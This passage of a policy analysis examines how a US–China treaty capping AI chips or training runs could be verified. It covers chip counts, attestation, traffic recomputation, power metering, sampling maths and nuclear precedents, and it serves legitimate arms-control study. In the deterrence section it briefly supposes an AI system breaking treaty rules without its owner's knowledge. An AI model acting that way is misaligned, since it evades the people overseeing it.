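Much of the current technical debate concerns a design in the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, in which Cankaya (2026) invites engineers to find mistakes. Many of the people working on such systems met in May 2026 at a one-day workshop run by two AI safety organisations, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended, according to the organisers' report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

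| Measure | Inputs | Output | Maturity | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | An inventory and access to the site | A count on a given date, and any broken seals | Usable now | Number, type and layout of chips |
| Attestation | A key inside each chip and a list of approved software | A signed report | On some chips, but weak against states | Chip identity, software and perhaps rough location |
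| Copying traffic and recomputing samples | Fingerprints of the traffic, the stored data and the model | Pass or fail for each sample | Parts exist, but no complete system | Very little if it works; models and user data if it fails |
| Monitoring power and entrances | Meters, cameras and searches | An estimate of computation and a record of movements | Equipment exists, but the analysis is unfinished | How busy the site is and what it receives |

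#### Counting and sealing chips

The owner first submits an inventory that gives the model, serial number and rack of every chip. Inspectors choose racks at random and compare the serial numbers with the list. They then put tamper-evident seals on the racks and cameras at the doors, so that they don't have to start again on the next visit. Harack and colleagues expect intensive inspections at first. After that, inspectors would return at random times, when the other side asked for a visit, or when the owner wanted to change the equipment.

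Krawec models her "hardware inventory report" on the itemised list of nuclear material that states give the IAEA for each facility. The report would cover memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment as well as chips. She rates its feasibility as low, whereas Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately. They are rating different things. Counting needs no new technology, but the report needs a body with the authority to demand it, and none exists.

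Repairs are the main practical problem with seals. If 5 per cent of site X's 20,000 GPUs needed replacing each year, technicians would open racks about 1,000 times, or nearly three times a day. The treaty would need a repair procedure, such as doing all repairs on camera and keeping the broken chips for inspectors. Cankaya does not think seals alone will be enough against a skilled state in the near future, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will also monitor the equipment.

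#### Attestation

An attestation is a cryptographically signed report from hardware about its identity or the software it runs. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts up, it calculates a short fingerprint of its software. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint with its key. The verifier checks the signature using information from the manufacturer, then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old report.

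Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because light can't travel farther than that and back in that time. Scher and Thiergart say this would need new chips or a second processor beside each existing one, and that anybody who extracted the key could fake the location.

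Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have "confidential computing", which combines attestation with encryption of the data the chip is processing. The *AViD Workshop 2026* report lists the limits of this technology. Users have to trust the chip's designer and whoever manages the keys, the protection against sophisticated physical attacks is limited, and current versions don't suit the largest models, whose parameters take several terabytes of memory.

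Engineers disagree about whether to keep developing on-chip verification features. Cankaya wants the field to give very low priority to developing AI chips that two rival states could both trust. He points out that researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip without adding any components, and that even an electron microscope could hardly detect it. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the security problems but keep on-chip features as one of their layers of verification, because they could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

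The doubts about attestation are serious enough that a treaty should not depend on it alone. It could still be useful as an inexpensive extra check, since a cheater would have to fake it as well as everything else.

#### Copying network traffic and recomputing samples

Cankaya's design avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. It works roughly as follows:

1. An optical splitter copies the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers.
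2. A simple device turns the copy into hashes, short fingerprints that change if anybody alters the data but don't reveal it. Both sides receive the hashes.
3. The owner keeps the original data and checks that the device has sent out nothing except hashes.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the owner must supply the matching data to a sealed computer room on the site.
5. Three sets of computers, one from each side and one from a third party, separately repeat the calculations.
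6. If the three agree, both sides learn whether the sample passed.

An owner that can't produce data matching a hash has failed the check. If the data match but repeating the calculation gives a different answer, someone has to find out whether the owner lied or a machine malfunctioned.

Parts of this system are already in commercial use. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and record its network traffic. But nobody has built the whole system or tested it against attack by a hostile government. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

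It may also be hard to repeat a calculation exactly. AI chips round off their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya argues that the owner can solve this by recording the type of hardware, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. An engineer who commented on Cankaya's draft objected that a single uncontrolled component would stop the results from matching. After Cankaya described his own tests, the engineer accepted that the problem was manageable for inference, but not for training.

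Cankaya suggests starting with inference, and checking finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. This is a poor fit for a treaty that caps training runs, because the method closest to being ready checks inference. It would be more useful for confirming that a site runs only approved models. Participants at the May workshop focused heavily on proving which version of a model is running, which the *AViD Workshop 2026* report describes as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

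The sealed room is the most sensitive part, since the verifier's computers would handle the owner's models and customer data there. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room could eventually be replaced by a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the data that went into it. These proofs are still slow. In one system Cankaya cites, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove that a fairly small model (13 billion parameters) had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. The workshop report expresses optimism that proofs will keep up with the largest models in the coming years.

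None of this helps with a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. A commenter raised this objection, and Cankaya agreed that tracking chips is an essential earlier step that his design doesn't cover.

#### Monitoring power and site entrances

A meter on the building's electricity supply measures the site's power use. Inspectors compare this with the power the declared chips should need for their declared work. If the site draws more, the owner has to explain why. Cameras and guards at the entrances record any equipment that goes in or out.

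The comparison depends on an accurate estimate of expected power use. Site X's first hall needs about 1.8 kilowatts for each GPU, including cooling. An error of 5 per cent in the expected total could hide about 1,000 extra GPUs. It is harder still to tell from power use what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings could reliably distinguish training from other work if a state tried to disguise it. Researchers presented early measurements on this question at the May workshop.

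"Power monitoring" also needs a definition, because how much it reveals depends on how often the meter takes a reading. According to Harack and colleagues, someone with 1,000 readings a second could extract data from a chip running an AI model, even if the chip uses confidential computing. They consider this infeasible with aggregated readings. An owner might accept an hourly total but have good reason to refuse much more detailed readings.

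Entrances are harder to watch than they were under the INF Treaty. The American inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for missiles, but an AI chip fits in a rucksack, so guards would have to search people as well as trucks. Cankaya also wants a continuous record of who enters and which devices they touch, and sensors to detect radio and sound signals that could carry data past the network taps. The sensors would send the verifier only an alarm.

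#### Using several measures together

Engineers widely agree that no single measure will be perfect, so a party that cheats should have to defeat several. If three measures each have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a breach, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. A chip count, a set of seals and a camera feed should be counted as one measure if they all depend on the same corrupt guard.

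The overviews disagree about how much each measure could do alone. Baker and colleagues argue that any of their six layers, including whistleblower programmes and interviews, could verify compliance if states implemented it fully. Harack and colleagues consider personnel too unreliable for an agreement to rest on, although such programmes could start much sooner than new hardware. Their view is more convincing, because a whistleblower programme works only if somebody who knows about the breach is willing to speak.

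### How many checks are enough?

Inspectors can't examine every chip, so they need random samples. Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips on an owner's list is missing. Each random check has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding a chip where it should be. The chance that *n* checks all find one is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share missing | Missing chips at a site with 20,000 | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
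|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 200 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 per cent takes about half as many checks again, but looking for a gap one-tenth the size takes ten times as many. (The formula is slightly pessimistic for a small site. Inspectors who never checked the same chip twice would need about 2,780 checks to find one of 20 missing chips among 20,000.)

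Opening whole racks is not necessarily easier than looking for individual chips. If the owner has removed three full racks of GPUs from site X's 278, or about 1 per cent of the total, inspectors would have to open 175 racks for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty place. The treaty should therefore specify what inspectors sample as well as how many samples they take.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing, not on the total. If a country declared 20 million chips, 299 checks would still give a 95 per cent chance of finding a 1 per cent gap. But that gap would be 200,000 chips, enough for a very large training run. The parties should set the standard as an amount of hardware and work out the share from that. To find a gap of 10,000 chips among 20 million with the same confidence, inspectors would need 5,990 checks.

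The same arithmetic applies to computer records. Cankaya imagines 200,000 GPUs that answer 17 billion requests a day. With 100 more GPUs producing zero-knowledge proofs, the owner could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If every proof was valid, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests had broken the rules. That could still be almost 5 million requests. How much they matter depends on what the treaty is trying to prevent. They would take trivial computation next to a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but they could be enough for a campaign of fraud or propaganda.

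A sample of declared chips also can't include chips that the owner left off the list. Finding those would require other measures, such as factory records, satellite images and intelligence.

### Significant quantities of plutonium and computing

The IAEA faces the same question about nuclear material. Its 2022 safeguards glossary states that it is "not possible to provide absolute assurance" and sets "credible assurances" as the aim. The agency also hopes that the risk of early detection will deter states, though it describes the level of deterrence as essentially impossible to quantify.

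Panda and McKeon describe the IAEA's core purpose as timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, and the agency sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the higher figure allows for losses in manufacture. The agency aims to detect a diversion within one month if the material is almost ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is still in spent fuel, and a year if it is low-enriched uranium. These deadlines broadly reflect how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

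An AI equivalent would have to combine chips and time. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 at half its rated speed performs about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run would take 2.3 million chip-days. It would last 234 days on 10,000 hidden chips but only 23 days on 100,000. A monthly check would come before the smaller group finished the run but might come too late for the larger one. The parties could choose 10,000 H100-equivalents as their significant quantity and six months as the deadline for detecting them, with shorter deadlines for larger numbers of hidden chips.

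The figures would go out of date sooner than the IAEA's, because algorithms improve. If they improve at the rate of Epoch AI's central estimate, in two years the 10,000 hidden chips could train an equally capable model in 29 days instead of 234. A commission would have to revise the quantity regularly, or the treaty could lower it automatically, as it could with a FLOP limit.

Detection would also have to come earlier than it does for nuclear material. Inspectors who discover that plutonium is missing may still recover it before anybody builds a bomb. Once a training run has finished, the owner can copy the model, and seizing the chips won't remove the copies.

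In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025), Su and Jia of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue against borrowing from nuclear policy, because simple comparisons with nuclear technology ignore differences in how AI works and affects the world, and a Cold War framework leaves out everyone except the two main rivals. Their argument is a good reason not to look for an AI version of the 8-kilogram threshold that will stay fixed for decades. It is a weaker objection to choosing an amount and a deadline before designing inspections, which would make sense for AI even without the nuclear precedent.

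Nobody has yet agreed on how much cheating would matter. Cankaya lists this among his open questions, asking whether defeating a slowdown would take several secret training runs or only one. Engineers can't settle the question, though they can calculate a sampling rate for any answer.

### Adequate or nearly certain?

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes a well-known test of effective verification from Paul Nitze, an American arms-control negotiator. If the other side broke the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect the violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The test allows small breaches to go undetected. It is close to what supporters of a treaty usually mean by "adequate" verification, though Daley warns that governments decide politically what is adequate.

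Cankaya adds an argument from deterrence. To go undetected, a cheating state has to escape every check. Cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. Suppose a monthly check has a 20 per cent chance of finding a breach. Over a year, the chance that at least one check finds it rises to 93 per cent. A 234-day training run would face seven monthly checks, which gives a 79 per cent chance of detection, but a 23-day run might face just one check, or none.

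A 20 per cent chance of missing a secret training run is far too high for someone who thinks a single run could produce an AI that nobody can control, because no penalty would help afterwards. The penalty also might not deter a government that expected the run to give it a decisive military advantage. The two camps can agree on every number in the calculation and still disagree about the treaty, because they differ on how much damage one breach would do.

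A commenter on the same draft pointed out another gap in deterrence. Deterrence assumes that the cheater is a government that cares about getting caught, but an AI system that broke the rules without its owner's knowledge might not care.

Harack and colleagues note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, though the INF Treaty came fairly close after years of negotiation and with a narrow focus on one kind of activity. They think states could adjust the level of certainty in AI verification by adding or removing measures, if they are willing to accept the expense, delay, slower computing and risk to their secrets.

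More checks also produce more false alarms. Cankaya expects a working system to screen millions of computing jobs a day. If it screened one million and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms a day. The agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated each one as a breach, but if they got used to ignoring alarms, they could miss a real breach. Commenters worried most about AI "inspector agents", which would judge whether a model's output showed a forbidden use. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate an alarm, but leaves others to design the procedure.

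For a cap on chips, adequate verification looks achievable with counting, seals and random samples. Near certainty about training runs isn't currently available, and the designs that might provide it have not been tested against a serious attack.

### Which measures have to be in the treaty?

Inspections under a cap on chips could begin before the parties agree on what "verification measure" means. Owners can declare their chips without a definition, and inspectors need only one measure to start, which is a count of the chips. The treaty would have to describe that count in full and state that voluntary reports can't replace it. A commission could add attestation, power readings or other measures later.

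Recomputation is different because nobody can go back and record last month's traffic. Before the first day, the parties would have to agree which cables to copy, how much data goes into each hash and which settings the owner must keep. Otherwise, the owner couldn't produce records that the other side could check. These choices would also affect the verdict. At site X, taps that copied only the traffic between the site and the outside world would miss everything that passed between its two halls. The owner could train whatever it liked while a commission argued. This dispute meets all three conditions, so it would block inspections under any training-run cap that relied on recomputation.

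The standard of certainty doesn't meet the first condition, because an owner would file the same declaration whether inspectors planned 299 checks or 459. A commission could change the number as inspectors gained experience. But disagreement over a number can stop a treaty even when everyone understands it, as it did in 1963, when the argument was over three or seven inspections. If either government insisted on near certainty about training runs before signing, better wording would not help, because no tested measure can yet provide it.

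## How could governments and experts reach agreed definitions?

The most promising route is for governments to appoint technical experts to draft the terms, then have both sides test the drafts at a real data centre. Nuclear negotiators used each method and made more progress than the five nuclear-weapon states did with their glossary. The United States and China have done neither for AI. Some critics think they shouldn't, and others think the wording matters little as long as neither government wants a limit.

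The available routes differ in who takes part and in what authority the result would have:

| Route | Who takes part | What they produce | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel glossaries | Non-officials from each side | Two lists of definitions | None unless governments adopt them |
| Standards body | Engineers in national delegations | One international standard | Voluntary unless a law or treaty cites it |
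| Official terminology list | Officials and their advisers | One list in both governments' names | Political, not legally binding |
| Mandated expert group | Scientists whom governments appoint | Technical reports and draft procedures | Advisory, but at governments' request |
| Joint trial | Government technical teams | Measurements and a tested procedure | Evidence for a text that governments then sign |

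### Lists and standards

The Brookings–CISS teams wrote separate definitions for most of their terms. The Straits Times reports in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that one participant, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, has called for a common definition of "meaningful human control". He fears that without one, the United States and China could use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy in their machines. The two countries could also use "computing power" to mean different things.

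The United States and the European Union already have an official list of AI terms, which they updated in April 2024 through their Trade and Technology Council. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* reports that they added 13 terms and revised 24 after taking outside experts' comments for four weeks. The new terms include "training data", and the revised ones include "model" and "synthetic data", so the list might help somebody draft a cap on training runs. None of the terms that Nextgov names concerns chips, clusters or data centres. The two sides wanted to align their approaches to AI and were not preparing to inspect each other.

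Allies can also agree on definitions of infrastructure that are too broad for inspection. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Its term "sensitive technology" includes goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and the inputs used to produce them, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A chip, a cooling pump and an engineer's know-how would all qualify. That may be fine for a promise to cooperate against smuggling, but an inspector couldn't use it to count anything. China also opposes such closed groupings, so it would have little reason to accept their wording.

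Standards bodies have the advantage that Chinese and American engineers already work together in them. Both countries belong to the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee's 2022 terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines training roughly as using data to determine or improve a model's parameters. Under that definition, generating synthetic data isn't training, so the hypothetical run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would stay below a limit of 10²⁶.

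The standard is much less useful for hardware. It has no rule for counting chips or for deciding where a data centre ends. It uses "inference" to mean drawing conclusions from premises, and "verification" in the engineering sense. These meanings suit people who build and buy AI systems, but they would confuse an inspector.

A separate ISO/IEC standard does explain how to calculate the ratio of the energy a data centre uses to the energy its computers use, which is the factor of 1.3 at site X. Treaty drafters could adopt that kind of measurement unchanged, since companies need it anyway. But neither government would let an industry committee decide which of its buildings a rival could enter.

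### Experts with a mandate

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, on a Swedish proposal, to work out how countries could share seismic data to detect nuclear tests. Governments appointed the members, who were mostly seismologists. Under their mandate, they could estimate what a network would detect but not judge whether that was good enough for a treaty, which kept them out of the main political argument. They kept working through the 1980s, when governments were not close to agreeing on a full test ban.

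The group also tested its ideas in worldwide exercises in 1984 and 1991, and began a third in 1995. National stations recorded earthquakes and explosions and sent the data to common centres in agreed formats. The people combining the data had a chance to notice if two countries had understood a reporting rule differently. Negotiations on a full test ban began in 1994, and the diplomats based much of their seismic monitoring network on the group's work. They finished the treaty in 1996.

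A similar expert group for AI could meet under the dialogue that the United States and China announced in September. Each government might appoint ten engineers and ask them to score the most common chips, choose a number format and work out how much power a given rack should draw. The engineers would have no say over the size of a cap or whether 299 random checks were enough. Their reports wouldn't bind anyone, but officials would find them harder to ignore than a think tank's glossary because both governments had asked for them.

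American officials wanted something similar before Xi's visit to Washington. Their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and authority to negotiate, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Jiang thought such a group unlikely and said it might "need some accident or crisis". A group without authority to negotiate might be easier to set up, because both governments would risk less by joining.

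Scoring chips mostly means reading specifications and running agreed tests, so a first list might take months. The seismologists took twenty years, longer than any chip in today's data centres will stay in use, because they had to develop much of the science and connect stations all over the world.

### Trying a definition out together

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until 1990. During the 1980s, the United States said the Soviet Union had probably violated the limit. Part of the dispute was about how to estimate an explosion's size from the seismic waves it sends through the ground. Waves from the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lost less strength on the way than waves from Nevada, so a formula based on Nevada tests made Soviet explosions look larger than they were.

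In August and September 1988, the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment. Each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while the other side's scientists measured it there. The Americans favoured a method in which the spreading shock wave crushed a cable in a nearby hole. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements. In 1990 the governments signed a new protocol with detailed procedures for both methods, and the treaty took effect that December.

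The two sides agreed on what a kiloton was, but they had no agreed way to convert an instrument reading into a number they could compare with the limit. AI negotiators would have the same problem with a power meter or a chip's data sheet, even though nobody disputes what an arithmetic operation is.

American and Chinese teams could hold a joint trial for AI in a data hall that neither side needed to keep secret. Using the same draft definition, each team would separately record how many chips it covered, how much computing power those chips had and where the site ended. If one team counted GPUs and the other counted modules, as could happen at site X, they could correct the draft before either government accused the other of lying.

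Smaller trials have begun between organisations that trust each other. An article in Lawfare describes one by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic. They showed how all parties could inspect a piece of code and then run it on private data from several organisations, without revealing the data to one another. This is encouraging, but none of the participants had a reason to sabotage the trial, whereas a rival state might have one.

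### What people are proposing now

In their essay on nuclear verification, Panda and McKeon propose an "expert verification exchange". They advise AI researchers to assemble technical advisers and prepare the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. They also think nuclear and AI experts need to talk to each other more. Some already do. About 60 people attended the event that produced the paper by Wan and colleagues. An exchange would have no authority of its own, but it could train the people whom a mandated group would later need.

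**A standing dialogue on incidents.** Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose an official body with four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange information routinely.
3. Set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. Consult after an incident and review it.

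A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials and representatives from industry and cybersecurity. Godek and Elmgren base the design on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that the two governments can sustain such talks if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both see some value in taking part.

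The maritime meetings are an imperfect precedent because China suspended them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. A body that drafts definitions could survive a break that long, but inspectors who depended on it to settle disputes might have to stop work. Godek and Elmgren are right to put definitions first, because the notification procedures they propose would depend on agreed terms. But their definitions would cover only risks and incidents, so another subgroup would have to define terms like "covered chip".

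Rival countries that research AI safety together could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give each other opportunities to do harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers these risks and finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable subjects for joint work. The argument is strongest for counting hardware, because a better way to count chips doesn't make anyone's model more capable. It is weaker for research on recognising training from a site's power use, because the same results could help a country disguise its training.

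Chinese and Western researchers have begun to cooperate in this way. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn goals for governing AI into concrete, checkable claims. The paper's twelve authors include Lu Chuanying, who contributed to the CISS essays, and the American scholar Jeffrey Ding. The group divides verification into approaches based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, which adds another way to sort the measures. They also discuss how both countries could come to trust joint research on verification, and say that finding acceptable arrangements will require help from public authorities and industry.

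The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia could help build verification methods because it has no leading AI developers to favour and no advanced AI programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. Australia also has experience from hosting 21 facilities in the test-ban treaty's monitoring system, the third most of any country. The article recommends that the government fund a research programme planned jointly by its nuclear safeguards office and its new AI Safety Institute, and suggests voluntary pilots in working data centres. Australia has 160 data centres and is developing 90 more, so it could easily host a joint trial.

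The article concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust an American ally equally. Its main precedent is from 1996, when Australia rescued the test-ban treaty by taking the text to the UN General Assembly after the Geneva talks, which required consensus, had stalled. But the treaty has still not taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

### Who would draft for each government?

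Neither government has an obvious group of experts to send. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know how to test advanced AI models often have no power over them and the officials with that power often lack the knowledge. It argues that because of this gap, even two willing presidents may get a channel for talks but no lasting process.

Most of the US government's expertise in testing these models is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which depends on voluntary arrangements with developers. The White House pushed out the centre's new head in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. The centre's annual budget is $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, according to the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

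The nearest Chinese equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes that doesn't test models itself. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. China's foreign ministry can send diplomats, but it can't direct the ministries and security agencies that manage AI.

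Asia Society focuses mainly on testing models. Counterpart agencies in the US and China are easier to find for chips and buildings, though they would be uneasy working together. The US Bureau of Industry and Security already scores chips for export control, and China's industry ministry helps set hardware standards and publishes national targets for computing power. Each has had to define some of these terms for its own purposes. But China would be even warier of showing the bureau a list of chips because the bureau also runs the export controls.

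Secrecy could make it even harder for governments to share a definition. An American executive order of June 2026 has security agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", because a published threshold could reveal what the United States can do in cyber operations. Although the US government can apply a secret definition to its own companies, it can't ask China to comply with a definition that China isn't allowed to see.

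Governments may also lack the facts they need to apply a definition. Delo points out that no American federal law requires developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. American officials could therefore agree with China on what counts as an incident and still not learn that one had happened.

### The case for agreeing on less

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, want the official talks to stay modest and not become a negotiation. Technical experts would share their methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side having to make concessions in return. Their precedent is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Each government already favoured that policy for its own reasons, so the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. MacCarthy and Schonander don't want the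 talks to aim even for shared norms for now, though limits might come up later, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also considers it far less important for the two countries to agree to do the same things than for each to get better at AI safety. This is persuasive for safety tests, because a Chinese laboratory can adopt a good test whatever the US government calls it. A cap on chips, however, is an agreement between the two countries, and neither can tell whether the other is complying if they count chips differently. Modest talks could still help with definitions, because experts who compare tests have to explain their terms. The two approaches would conflict only when someone proposed a limit.

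R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but advises Washington to sign nothing. It cites two earlier treaties as warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, but Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934, after the other navies had spent years planning around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. In both cases the honest parties restrained themselves and the defector gained. R Street thinks an AI treaty would be even riskier, because a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same as one that doesn't, and "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage".

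Navies had measured ships in different ways, so the naval powers had to create a common measure of tonnage. In the Washington Naval Treaty, they agreed to count a ship's weight fully equipped but without fuel or spare boiler water. Total processing performance could serve as the common measure for chips. Japan and Italy still built cruisers well above their declared weights, but nobody was inspecting the ships. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections either. These precedents are a good argument against signing limits that nobody can check, but a weaker argument against limits on chips that inspectors could count.

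Agreed definitions would probably not reassure R Street, which lists "verifiable metrics" as something the talks must avoid. It expects agreed measures to lead to binding limits, which it thinks would help other countries overtake the United States. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect Beijing to cheat. These critics would see a better definition of computing power only as a way to make a bad agreement easier to reach.

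Arms-control negotiators raise a more practical objection. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, interviewed leading negotiators and published the results as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty has no chance because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that the technology to verify Chinese compliance with confidence does not exist yet. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to negotiate a slowdown only after a disaster. Jeremie's example is an AI incident that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million.

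Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) also expresses doubt about treaties. It describes the old approach as unlikely to work with three nuclear "peers" and unresolved disputes in several regions, but describes cooperation on AI in nuclear systems as more promising.

The negotiators may well be right about a treaty, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. But the SALT I agreement on missile launchers needed only a simple majority in each house of Congress, and the AI arrangements of September 2026 needed no vote. The Harris brothers' scenario is also a reason to prepare definitions early. After such a disaster, two presidents could quickly agree on a limit, but their officials would still have to decide what to count.

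### Is political will the real constraint?

People who took part in the 2024 Geneva talks mostly blame a lack of will, which a glossary would not have changed. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side chose not to take AI risk seriously and played for geopolitical advantage. Center is not a neutral source, but four people who attended gave a similar account to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

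Good definitions also wouldn't settle the hardest question, which is how much computing power each country may have. Hindustan Times reports an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power. Suppose the two governments agreed on a unit, counted their chips and found 7 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1 million in China. A freeze would preserve the American lead. An equal cap of 1 million would make the United States give up six-sevenths of its computing power, while an equal cap of 7 million would let China expand sevenfold before it had to stop. Choosing among these options is a political decision that engineers can't make for their governments. The naval powers of 1922 agreed on a ratio that allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five American tons, and Japanese resentment of it contributed to Japan's withdrawal.

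A government that expects to win the AI race for good has little reason to accept inspectors, however carefully their mandate is defined. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins". Daley thinks even an agreement to warn each other about large training runs would be plausible only if neither side expected a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly.

Yet political will can change much faster than experts can draft definitions. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. Four months later the two governments announced a dialogue, and by late November Trump was promising joint guardrails. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said a deal between the two countries' leaders could be "a one-page document". One page would be enough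 to state a limit, but it took about twenty pages to explain the definitions in New START.

The history of nuclear testing suggests that political will decides whether governments reach an agreement, and technical preparation affects how quickly they can reach it. The 1988 experiment was possible only because Mikhail Gorbachev's government let American scientists onto a Soviet test site, but it also gave negotiators two tested methods to put in the protocol. The seismologists' work was ready when governments finally wanted a full test ban, and diplomats negotiated the treaty in less than three years. The US Senate still rejected it in 1999, with several senators arguing that nobody could verify it well enough.
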